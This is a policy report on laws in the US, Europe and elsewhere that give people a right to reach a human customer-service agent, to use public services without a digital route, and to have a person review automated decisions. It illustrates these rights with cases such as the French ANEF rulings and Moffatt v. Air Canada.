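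Under the New York proposal, a business that broke the rule would be fined and would owe restitution to the customers it harmed, so the router customer could get her $140 back. California's law contains no such remedy. The New York proposal would also prevent businesses from citing their use of technology as a defence for breaking any consumer or worker protection rule the department enforces. If an agent invented a refund policy, for example, the company couldn't excuse itself by blaming the software.

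New York City can't yet act against many of these practices because its consumer protection department must complete a long rulemaking process before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that step. Another pending bill, the POWER Act, would let consumers themselves sue businesses, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

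The rule is still a proposal, and the department could change any of these provisions. It planned a hearing for 19 November and is taking comments until 18 December. Commissioner Samuel Levine has said that businesses will then get a transition period.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In 2025, two US senators proposed the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would require anyone answering a customer service call to disclose their location and whether they are an AI. The customer could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. The bill is partly meant to protect American jobs, and a clerk's location matters little to a customer disputing a charge if the clerk can't cancel it.

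Sundaram reports that lawmakers in 37 states have introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots. Most of the ones that passed either protect children or require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and few deal with customer service.

### What businesses object to

The most detailed case against a legal mandate is CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter signed on behalf of banks, insurers, technology companies and other businesses. It responds to the 10 June version of the bill, and the legislature later made some of the requested changes.

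CalChamber argues that time limits make employees hurry. A hurried clerk may skip an identity check or give a wrong answer, and the customer then has to call again. The enacted limits cover only the wait to reach a clerk, so a clerk can spend 40 minutes on the router dispute without breaking them. But he will still feel some pressure, because the next caller's 15 minutes have already started. Having enough staff solves this, and a company that is short of staff gets some relief when customers can choose an appointment instead.

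CalChamber expects companies to pass the cost of staff on to customers through higher prices, and warns that they might have to staff for their busiest hour all day. Companies probably would pass on at least part of the cost. However, poor service already harms the customers whom the agent fails, and higher prices would spread that burden among all customers. The objection about staffing for the busiest hour was stronger against the five-minute limit than it is against the enacted law, because a company can now move calls from a busy hour to a quiet one by making appointments, though only within one business day. CalChamber had asked for 48 hours.

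A uniform time limit can also interfere with triage. CalChamber points out that utilities need to answer emergencies before routine questions, but the law treats a gas leak and a question about a bill alike. It could even lead a manager who cares only about compliance to answer someone who has waited 14 minutes before someone who has waited 16 and is reporting fraud, because the company has already missed the limit for the second caller. The law allows a company to avoid this by connecting urgent callers immediately and offering the rest an appointment, but doesn't require it to, and the company still has to find out which calls are urgent.

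Some businesses objected that the bill treated free apps like paid subscriptions, a complaint the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes from InternetWorks, an industry group. One conversation with a clerk may cost a free service more than it earns from the user. The legislature accepted the argument, and the enacted law counts only services that customers pay for, excluding free versions of services that also have a paid version.

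This exemption is reasonable for a free game but harder to defend for a free email account, since someone locked out of it may also lose access to her bank, photographs and years of correspondence. The law gives her no right to reach a person, however large the company. Spain's law also applies mainly to paid services, but it covers basic services that are free only during a promotion. A compromise would be to require human help for a few serious problems with free accounts, such as theft or loss of access, and leave everything else to software. The cost would then depend on how often those problems occur rather than on the total number of users.

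Business groups also won changes that make the law more workable without weakening it much for customers. The law now uses a customer's account address to determine residence, so clerks don't have to ask callers where they are. It also exempts phone lines that serve only other businesses.

### Whether any live person is enough

In the same letter, CalChamber asked whether a company meets the 15-minute limit by connecting a customer to "any live representative", or whether that person must be able to solve the customer's problem, but the legislature didn't answer. The enacted law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support as an employee, contractor or representative of the business, and doesn't mention training, access to records or authority in that definition.

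Suppose the router customer types "agent" and waits 14 minutes for a contractor, who can read her account but can't change it. He transfers her to billing, which can't correct the warehouse log and sends her to the warehouse team. That team corrects the log but can't issue a credit, so it sends her back to billing. If she waits 14 minutes after each transfer, no single wait exceeds 15 minutes and the total is 56 minutes, which is under an hour. If billing then tells her that the credit needs a supervisor who has gone home, she still owes $140 even though the company has kept within every time limit.

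A prosecutor could argue that this isn't a good-faith effort. The right belongs to customers "who require customer assistance", and a contractor who can't do anything arguably doesn't provide any. The argument would be stronger if internal documents showed that the company had deliberately sent customers first to people who had no power to help. But courts usually start with a law's definitions, and the definition here is broad. Lawmakers also knew about the question before they passed the bill, which makes it harder to claim that they meant to require more than they wrote.

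Spain's law goes further by requiring that the person who answers have suitable training. A well-trained operator may still lack the authority to cancel a charge, but the law also sets deadlines for resolving complaints, so a company that answers quickly and then does nothing can still break the law. The EU's directive requires neither the training nor the deadlines. The records proposed in New York would show whether a customer reached a person but, as Brinsa points out, not whether that person corrected the charge.

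There is good reason not to require companies to connect customers to an expert within 15 minutes. Specialists such as those CalChamber mentions, in fraud, technical support and languages, work in small teams that are expensive to staff well enough to answer quickly. A company may also not know which specialist a customer needs until someone has talked to her.

A law could set two time limits. A trained person would have to answer within 15 minutes and take responsibility for the case, and someone with the authority to decide it would have to do so within a few days. The router customer would then need to explain the problem only once, and the person who answered, rather than the customer, would have to find out who can correct the log and issue the credit. California has enacted the first limit without the training requirement, and a company there can comply by hiring people who have no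 authority to resolve the problem.

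## Rights to use public services without the digital route

A customer who can't get past her broadband company's AI agent may be able to switch companies, but a foreign student can get a French residence permit only from the French state. If the state's website won't accept her application, she may lose the right to stay in the country. People also can't avoid dealing with the state, which can fine them if they don't file a tax return.

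Many public services are legal rights. Someone who meets the conditions for a disability benefit is entitled to it, so an office that makes it impossible to apply denies them that right. The studies of closed welfare offices show that even longer journeys and queues can keep people from getting benefits they are entitled to.

Some legislatures have therefore created a right to another channel. Elsewhere, people have asked courts to derive one from older law. Under the principle of equal access, a public service must be open to everyone it is meant for. Discrimination law can forbid treating people identically when their situations are very different, so a single online form may discriminate against people who can't use it. Disability law requires adjustments for disabled people, and a few places recognise a right to good administration, which covers how an office treats anyone who deals with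 it.

### What the French court allowed and required

In March 2021 the French government issued a decree requiring applicants for certain residence permits to use a website, now known as ANEF. The rule applied to students from May and soon afterwards to some skilled workers and researchers. La Cimade, which helps migrants, and other associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree.

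On 3 June 2022 the Conseil d'État (2022) decided that the government could make an online procedure compulsory by decree, without a vote in parliament. The associations that brought the case had relied on equality, the continuity of public services, disability law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but the court held that none of these forbids online-only procedures in principle. It also found that people's right under French law to contact the administration electronically doesn't prevent the government from requiring them to do so.

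But the government can do so only if people keep normal access to the service and can exercise their rights in practice. It has to consider what the service is for, how complicated the procedure is, what happens to people who fail to complete it, how the digital tool works and who has to use it.

Residence permit applications are complicated, and the consequences of failure are severe, so the court set two conditions for requiring people to apply online. The state must help people who lack a device or struggle with the procedure, in person if remote help isn't enough. It must also offer another way to apply to anyone who still can't apply online because of the website's design or how it works. The court annulled the decree to the extent that it didn't provide this alternative. Until the government added one, officials had to let people who were blocked online apply by other means. The court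 also faulted the government for making the website compulsory in May 2021 but not fully providing the help until November.

The Conseil d'État's ruling doesn't give anyone a right to choose paper. A person without a computer gets help using the website, and only someone who can't complete the procedure because of the website itself gets another channel. According to the court's summary, *Can individuals be obliged to carry out administrative procedures online?*, another channel is necessary for procedures that are "particularly complex or sensitive", so a simple procedure might lawfully be online only.

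On the same day, the court said that prefectures, the local offices of the state, had no power to make their own online booking systems compulsory for permits outside ANEF. Prefectures gradually stopped using those systems for people asking to legalise their stay, but many introduced a "pre-application" instead, according to France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2026). To request an appointment in the Paris region, applicants have to fill in a form that takes more than 90 minutes and attach an almost complete file. They can do this online or by post, but either way they may wait months or years to apply.

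### Proving that the website has failed

Since August 2023, applicants blocked by ANEF have been able to apply in person by appointment, but only after a national contact centre or a digital help desk at the prefecture confirms that they can't apply online.

The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, found that these services generally don't provide the confirmation, because the rules don't say how they should. Only a minority of prefecture websites explained how to book the appointment. An internal circular sets short deadlines, but the government never published it, so applicants don't know about it and can't rely on it. Many get an appointment only after complaining to the ombudsman or going to an emergency judge.

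The court was less critical when associations brought a second case. In its ruling of 5 May 2026, the Conseil d'État (2026) cited the ministry's figures for the first half of 2025, when the contact centre reported 1,546 blocked applicants. Staff helped 171 of them apply through the website and referred the other 1,375 to prefectures for the substitute route. In 2024, people waited an average of 11 days if their cases came through the contact centre and 8 days if they came through a help desk. The court accepted that some prefectures might be failing but found no proof of a serious nationwide breach.

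Two months later, the ombudsman reported still receiving very many complaints from people who should have had access to the route weeks or months earlier. Both accounts could be accurate, because the ministry's average leaves out anyone the contact centre never confirmed as blocked. The centre received 980,000 calls and 2.8 million emails in 2024, so 1,546 cases in six months is very few. Either the website works for nearly everyone, or staff rarely confirm when it doesn't. The complaints don't show which explanation is right, because the people who complain aren't a representative sample.

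Official processing times also leave out the months that someone spends trying to submit an application, because they start when an office registers it. By this measure, the average time to issue a permit rose from 78 days in 2019 to 110 in 2023 in the 65 prefectures that answered the ombudsman's survey.

The associations did win on several faults in the website. One closely resembles the dispute over the returned router. ANEF refused some renewals because its records wrongly showed that the applicant had never collected or handed over an earlier permit. An official had forgotten to enter the transaction, and the website gave applicants no way to report the mistake. The court ordered the ministry to fix this, even though the substitute route might have helped some of these people individually.

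The court gave the ministry six months from the ruling, until November 2026, to correct most of the faults, and twelve months to let people apply for more than one kind of permit at once. The Conseil d'État's English summary, *Public services*, gives six months for both.

The ombudsman has recommended a simpler rule that would let anyone complete any procedure through a non-digital channel without first meeting a condition, such as proving that a website had failed.

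### Brussels: a counter, a phone line and the post

Brussels has adopted something close to that rule. An early 2024 law on the digital transition requires the region's public authorities to put their procedures online, help people use them, and offer an offline alternative. At a minimum, they must provide in-person reception, a telephone service and contact by post. They do not have to offer the alternative for procedures people carry out as part of their work.

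An early draft of the Belgian law would have let authorities choose between a counter and a phone line. Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, asked the government to justify that choice, noting that a phone line is useful only to people with a phone. The final law requires a counter, a phone line and contact by post. Requiring all three makes sense because each excludes some people. For example, a person who can't read can't write a letter, and a deaf person may be unable to use the phone.

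However, the law allows authorities to replace these channels with other measures that offer an equivalent level of service. It also excuses them from some duties that would be a disproportionate burden. Lire et Écrire, a literacy organisation, other associations and two trade unions challenged both provisions because they feared an authority could use them to go entirely digital. They relied on the constitution's guarantees of equality, social rights and the inclusion of disabled people.

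The regional government answered that some public bodies are too small to run a counter, a phone line and a postal service. It wanted to allow home visits, travelling offices and agreements for one authority to receive visitors for another, and warned that fixed rules would soon become obsolete. The associations asked why an authority that couldn't afford to run everything should give up the counter rather than the website.

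In September 2025, Belgium's constitutional court rejected the challenge (Cour constitutionnelle, *Arrêt n° 126/2025*), but only because it read the law in a way that removed most of the associations' objection. Under this reading, any replacement for the three channels must be non-digital and match the service each would have given. The exception for disproportionate burdens doesn't apply to the three channels. Although it formally lost, Lire et Écrire (2025) described the result as confirmation that Brussels can't have an all-digital administration.

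The court said that a law would have disproportionate effects if people who struggle with technology lost effective access to a public service for lack of a non-digital route. It didn't find that the constitution itself requires a counter, a phone line and a postal address. Its ruling still goes further than the French one, which accepts a compulsory website as long as people get help with it.

Enforcement may be the weak point. People can report an authority that breaks the law, but the associations told the court that a report can lead only to recommendations.

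### Spain's right to choose, and Catalonia's rule on appointments

In Spain, Article 14 of Law 39/2015 lets individuals choose whether to deal with the administration electronically, without giving a reason, and change that choice at any time. Companies must use electronic means, as must professionals such as lawyers when they act in that capacity. A public body can extend the obligation by regulation to groups of individuals who demonstrably have the means and skills to comply.

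Spain's tax authority tried to require everyone who files an income tax return to do so online. In July 2023 the Supreme Court struck this down because the authority hadn't shown that all taxpayers were able to file online. By the end of the year, the government had changed the income tax law to allow compulsory online filing, provided that the authority gives personal help to people who need it. A later law can weaken or remove a right granted by an ordinary law, and this change moved Spain towards the French arrangement for tax returns.

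A right to use a counter is also worth little to someone who can't get an appointment there, particularly if the only way to book is online. *Ley 9/2025, de 13 de noviembre, de modificación de la Ley 26/2010* (Generalitat de Catalunya, 2025) allows public offices in Catalonia to offer appointments to improve their service, but never to make them compulsory. According to its preamble, compulsory appointments can prevent people from exercising their rights, especially people who are vulnerable or have trouble with technology.

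Appointments are useful because they spread visitors over the day, so an office needs fewer spare staff and visitors don't have to queue. If an office must admit everyone who walks in, they may wait for hours, which people with jobs or small children may find harder than booking. The Catalan rule lets an office keep appointments for people who want them, but it works well only if the office also has enough staff for people who come without one.

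Any provision that requires spending takes effect only with the next year's budget law. An office could argue that it needs more staff to serve people without appointments, so the ban has to wait until then.

People in Catalonia can also choose between offices, the phone and electronic means when they need information or guidance, but only from the channels "available at any given time". This is weaker than the Brussels law, which lists the channels that must exist. However, the Generalitat de Catalunya must publish a yearly report on waiting times, appointments, complaints and in-person service, broken down by area. That would make it harder for an office to let its in-person service decline unnoticed.

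The same law also lets people in Catalonia correct a first error made in good faith, such as entering the wrong income, without being fined or losing a benefit. This could help someone whom an AI agent has misunderstood, since they may not notice until later what it entered on their behalf.

### The German campaign against digital compulsion

Digitalcourage, a German digital rights association, has campaigned since 2024 for a new constitutional right to live without *Digitalzwang*, or digital compulsion. The group wants people to be able to use essential services without a smartphone, an app or an online account. Its demand covers companies as well as public offices, partly because companies now provide many services that the state once ran. Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, stopped issuing its discount card in plastic in 2024.

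Amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, so the campaign is unlikely to succeed. But Germans have made some progress without an amendment. In July 2025 a Frankfurt court ruled that Deutsche Bahn had broken data protection law by demanding an email address or phone number from everyone who bought its cheapest tickets. The railway didn't need this information to carry a passenger. This argument works only when a service asks for data it doesn't need, and a benefits office usually needs to know who is applying.

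The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has a broader guarantee. Since 2014 its constitution has required the state to secure personal, written and electronic access to its authorities and courts, and has forbidden it to disadvantage anyone for the kind of access they use. A constitutional right to choose a channel is therefore possible in a modern administration. Its cost and the number of people who rely on it would be worth studying.

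### The American human alternative

In the United States, the idea of a human alternative to AI gained and lost support within three years. The last of five principles in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead, where appropriate. It gave the example of an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to have a smartphone to prove their identity, with no human option readily available. The Blueprint wasn't binding, so applicants couldn't have enforced it in court.

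In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10, which covered federal agencies' use of AI that affects people's rights, for example by helping to decide who gets a benefit. From December 2024, agencies had to offer a convenient and prominent way to opt out of the AI and deal with a person, where this was practicable. The requirement didn't apply to AI used only to detect fraud or investigate crime, and senior officials could waive it.

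President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and in April a new memo, M-25-21, replaced the old one. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply its safeguards to what it calls high-impact AI. They must test and monitor these systems, keep people overseeing them, and offer a human review or appeal where appropriate. The memo has no general requirement that agencies let people opt out beforehand, so an applicant may be able to contest an AI's decision but can't insist on applying through a person.

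The change may have mattered less in practice than it appears. The 2024 memo applied mainly to AI that served as a principal basis for a decision about someone. The Social Security Administration's phone bot answers common questions and doesn't decide claims, so the agency could have argued that the opt-out didn't apply, even though some callers couldn't get past the bot.

The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act (2018) is less well known but offers more lasting protection. It requires federal agencies to put their forms and services online, but also to keep an accessible way of completing those services in person, on paper or by other means, so that people who can't use digital services don't lose access. The law places this duty on agencies but doesn't specify what an individual can do if an agency neglects it. It also doesn't protect people who can use digital services but would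 prefer not to.

### A British helpline that closed for a day

On 19 March 2024 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline from April to September every year and direct callers to its website. The line serves people who report their own income, including most of the self-employed. Accountants, business groups and members of parliament objected, the chancellor intervened, and HMRC dropped the plan the next day.

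HMRC gave way because of the political reaction, and no court was involved. British taxpayers have no general right to a phone line, though disabled people can ask for reasonable adjustments under the Equality Act 2010. The political reaction also worked far faster than a lawsuit would have. The French associations waited more than a year for each of their two rulings.

This is a fair argument against creating new rights. Elected officials can weigh a helpline against other uses of the money, and they can act overnight. But the helpline had millions of users, all of whom were represented by a member of parliament and many of whom had accountants. Applicants for French residence permits can't vote in national elections. A legal right matters most to people like them, who have no political influence when an office closes a route they need.

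HMRC also had a serious reason for its plan. It said that its staff were struggling to answer everyone and that callers could have resolved most of their queries online, and keeping the line open did not shorten the queue.

### The right not to use the internet

Some legal scholars treat all these cases as parts of a single human right. Völkerrechtsblog's *It's All About Choice* (2021), an early statement of the idea, connected it to existing rights such as a fair trial and freedom of expression. Dariusz Kloza develops it in *The right not to use the internet* (2024), arguing that the internet has become a "de facto obligation" for anyone who exercises rights or fulfils duties. A later collection by Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues, *The Right Not to Use the Internet*, also covers what being offline means for democracy. In Belgium, Lire et Écrire (2024) has campaigned to put the right into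 the national constitution.

A right of this kind would belong to everyone, including people who are good with computers. Its supporters can argue that it protects privacy, since a person who applies online leaves data behind that a visitor to a counter doesn't. They can also argue that a universal right spares people from having to prove they need it. In France, people have to prove that they tried and failed to use the website, which is hardest for those who most need another route.

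The main objection to these rights is cost. Suppose an office receives 100,000 applications a year. Its counter costs €300,000 a year to keep open, plus €12 for each application it handles. When half of the applicants used the counter, it cost €900,000 a year, or €18 per application. Now that only 8,000 people use it, the total has fallen to €396,000, but the cost per application has risen to €49.50. A finance minister could reasonably ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Spread over all 100,000 applicants, however, the counter costs just under €4 each.

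The office might try to save money by admitting only people who can't use the website. Suppose that describes 5,000 of the 8,000, and the other 3,000 simply prefer the counter. Suppose also that a test of need turns away all 3,000, but wrongly turns away one in five of the 5,000. The office saves 4,000 × €12 = €48,000, minus the cost of the test, and 1,000 people who can't use the website can't apply. Most of the expense is in keeping the counter open, so admitting people who merely prefer it adds little. It would add more if tens of thousands preferred it, because the office would then need a bigger counter.

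Keeping a paper route can also preserve bad service. The Brussels legislature expected digital handling to be faster and safer and to prevent almost all lost files. An office that can always fall back on paper has less reason to fix a confusing website, and people who use paper may wait longest. Some of them would be better off if the office spent its money on a website that worked for them, or on an AI agent that spoke their language.

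Part of this objection disappears if the clerk at the counter enters the application in the same system as everyone else's. The applicant doesn't have to use the internet, and the office doesn't keep a second set of files that could get lost. To prevent second-class treatment, Brussels also requires an equivalent level of service, and Schleswig-Holstein forbids any disadvantage. Deadlines would still have to allow for the post, because letters take longer than emails.

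Other scholars doubt that a new right is necessary, because existing human rights law in Europe already protects people who are offline. The Belgian ruling supports them, since the court relied on guarantees of equality and inclusion already in the constitution. But the French court considered similar principles and allowed a compulsory website. A separate right would make the outcome depend less on which court hears the case, though it would be harder to enact and might guarantee more than small public bodies can deliver.

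### When an AI agent answers

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with websites in mind. The rules extend fairly easily to an AI agent that replaces a website's forms, because the agent is still part of a digital service. The French test requires the government to consider how its digital tool works and who has to use it, which would include whether an agent works for people who speak little French.

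In the 2026 ruling, the Conseil d'État also rejected the ministry's argument that an ANEF applicant who qualified for a second kind of permit could mention it in a comments box, because she couldn't attach the documents to prove she qualified. An AI agent that lets someone explain her case at length but can't accept her evidence would be open to the same criticism.

An agent's failure would be harder to prove than a website's. When a page won't load, the applicant can photograph the error message. When an agent gives her the wrong answer, the conversation looks normal, and she would have to convince a contact centre that she had been unable to apply. A right that depends on proof of failure therefore protects her less when the service uses an agent than when it uses an online form. A right to choose another channel is unaffected because it requires no such proof.

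A public phone line answered by an AI agent raises a different problem, since the caller doesn't need a computer, an account or the internet. The Brussels law requires "a telephone service" without specifying who answers, and no court has decided whether an AI agent is enough. An authority could argue that its agent satisfies the law because anyone with a phone can use it, day or night. The associations could reply that the Cour constitutionnelle calls the phone one of three non-digital guarantees, and that a conversation with software is digital however the caller reaches it. The legislature also said that authorities must offer service at least as good as before they moved a procedure online, including in quality and waiting time. The agent would probably meet that standard on waiting time, but it would fail on quality for a caller whose speech it can't recognise.

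Other laws are no clearer. Catalan law treats the phone and electronic means as separate choices but doesn't specify which of the two covers an AI phone line. The American law of 2018 allows access, in substance, in person, on paper or by other means, and an agency could claim that its phone bot is one of those other means. Schleswig-Holstein's guarantee of personal access is probably the hardest to satisfy with software. In France, a caller might do better to rely on the general duty, restated by the court in 2026, that whoever runs a public service must correct faults that abnormally restrict access to it. That duty applies whether the fault is in a website, a phone line or a counter.

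Banning AI agents from public phone lines would be a poor solution. Many people choose to use AI to learn about public services. Jordan and colleagues cite a survey in which 21 percent of Australians said they used generative AI to find information about government services. An agent on an ordinary phone line could also help people without internet access when offices are closed.

A legislature could instead require a phone line on which callers can reach a member of staff. The first draft of the Brussels law came close by promising "interactions" with an employee of the public authority, in person or by phone. The legislature dropped that phrase when it rewrote the article to make the non-digital alternative explicit. It seems to have had websites in mind, and nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone meant to let software answer the phone.

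## Rights to have a person review a machine's decision

Speaking to a person is different from having a person review a decision. Suppose software at a benefits office refuses a woman housing support because it has counted her brother's wages as hers. A clerk at the counter agrees that this is a mistake but has no power to reopen the case, so the woman hasn't had a review. Another applicant with the same problem posts a form, and an official he never meets reviews his payslips and grants the support.

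### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. A refusal of housing support qualifies, but a disputed $140 router charge is probably too small.

An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If it relies on a law, that law must set the safeguards, so a benefits claimant's right to a human reviewer may depend on national legislation.

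The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

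By the same reasoning, an official who signs nearly every refusal that software recommends may not count as the one who decides. The court didn't say how often officials must disagree with the software.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, partly to confirm that a company may automate a contract decision even when a person could have made it. As of July 2026, the package containing that proposal had not yet completed the EU's legislative process, and disagreement had delayed a vote, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

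The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without one of the GDPR's three justifications, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can't avoid the rules by having someone approve decisions without properly considering them.

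These safeguards only help people who know that a machine was involved. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI and public services in Britain, some of whom described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into tools such as ChatGPT. If a chatbot's answer shaped a decision about a disabled child's schooling, the parents would see only an official's letter and have no reason to ask for a person to review the decision.

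### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use high-risk systems, including software that helps decide who gets public benefits or credit. An agent that only answers billing questions isn't high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

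These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. According to Steptoe, another law firm, they now start on 2 December 2027 for benefits, credit and the other uses listed in the act's Annex III.

The status of Article 86, which lets people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that harmed them, is less clear. The postponement covers parts of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally the right has applied since August 2026. However, the provisions that define high-risk systems are among those postponed, so someone who asked for an explanation today could face an argument about whether the right exists yet. She might do better to rely on the GDPR, since the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used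 their data. But an explanation isn't a review, so the woman could learn that the software had counted her brother's wages and still have no housing support.

The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain after an online platform removes their post or suspends their account. The platform can't decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. The act doesn't clearly require anyone to read each complaint, so a platform might argue that software can draft every answer while staff supervise in bulk. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which is a useful check on a company that reviews its own decisions. The rules on complaints exempt most small companies.

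### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new AI law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only to decisions in finance, housing, education, employment or health care that software makes without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company without such a person must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The rules don't cover public benefits, so they wouldn't help the woman refused housing support.

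Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the state replaced the law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). xAI's pending case could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

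The new law covers software that materially influences decisions in areas including public benefits and insurance, even if a person makes the decision. Someone who gets an adverse decision can have incorrect data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence available, and understand the system's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". In a case like the housing refusal, the reviewer would have to read the payslips as well as the software's income total.

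But companies owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Draft rules from August in the Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) would require the company to prove that a review was unreasonable. The rules would presume a review reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing. The company would have to complete the review within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the decision in the meantime.

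One example in the draft undercuts these standards. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card because of her credit score. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended but doesn't examine the underlying evidence. If her credit file contained a stranger's debt, the software would have worked as intended and still reached the wrong decision. She could ask for a correction only if she knew about the error. The example also fits poorly with the law's requirement to consider the evidence. The attorney general revised the draft in October and has until 1 January to adopt final rules.

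Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two fifths of a full-time job for enforcement in the first year. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the organisations most likely to use such software. For example, insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying, and most health-care organisations don't have to offer the review.

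### A doctor's signature on insurance denials

Several other states require a person to be involved before a health insurer refuses care, so patients don't have to ask for one. Since 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally since July 2026. However, state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through their jobs.

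Review by a qualified person can still be a formality. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged tests that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process applied to routine, low-cost tests. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours instead of 100, which would require more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

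Review after a refusal depends on people asking for it, and few do. KFF, a health research group, studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use. In 2023 insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals and won at least partly in 81.7 percent of those appeals, or about 306,000 cases. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, but if only one in ten of the refusals nobody appealed was wrong, that would be 280,000 wrong refusals. The figures include refusals made without AI.

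### When there is no decision to review

An AI agent can keep someone from getting a benefit without making any decision. Suppose a woman asks the benefits office's agent about housing support and mentions that her brother works. The agent tells her the household probably earns too much, and she closes the chat. The office has no application or refusal on record, so a reviewer has nothing to reopen. The agent could do the same harm by sending her to the wrong programme, or by letting the deadline pass while it keeps asking for a document it can't accept.

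Colorado's law doesn't count "customer service triage" and "administrative routing" as consequential decisions unless they materially influence someone's access to a service. The woman could argue that the agent's answer did. But the law also excludes conversational software that gives information or referrals, if it isn't intended for consequential decisions and its terms forbid that use. An agent that only gives advice could therefore fall outside the law, even if it discourages many people.

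In Europe, a lawyer might apply the reasoning from the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, though this argument is untested. If nearly everyone gives up when the agent tells them they won't qualify, the agent's answer decides the outcome in practice, as the credit score did. The argument's weak point is that a lender acted on SCHUFA's score, whereas here the applicant herself acts on the agent's answer.

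A simpler solution is to let people force a decision. American food aid rules come close to this. An applicant can file on the day she first contacts the office, before any interview, with a form that contains only her name, address and signature. Benefits usually run from the filing date. If every agent had to offer the same option, someone it had advised against applying could still apply, and the office would have to give her a decision she could appeal. The office would receive more hopeless applications, but an agent could help it process them.

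### What liability adds

Liability for wrong information can help someone who has no decision to challenge. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. It refused him the money, even though an employee he reached admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem.

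In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should check one part of the website against another. It also rejected what it took to be a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

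The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, and had a screenshot as evidence. The woman with the working brother would have to prove what the agent told her, that she would otherwise have applied, and that she would have qualified. Even if she succeeded, the compensation might not include the housing support itself.

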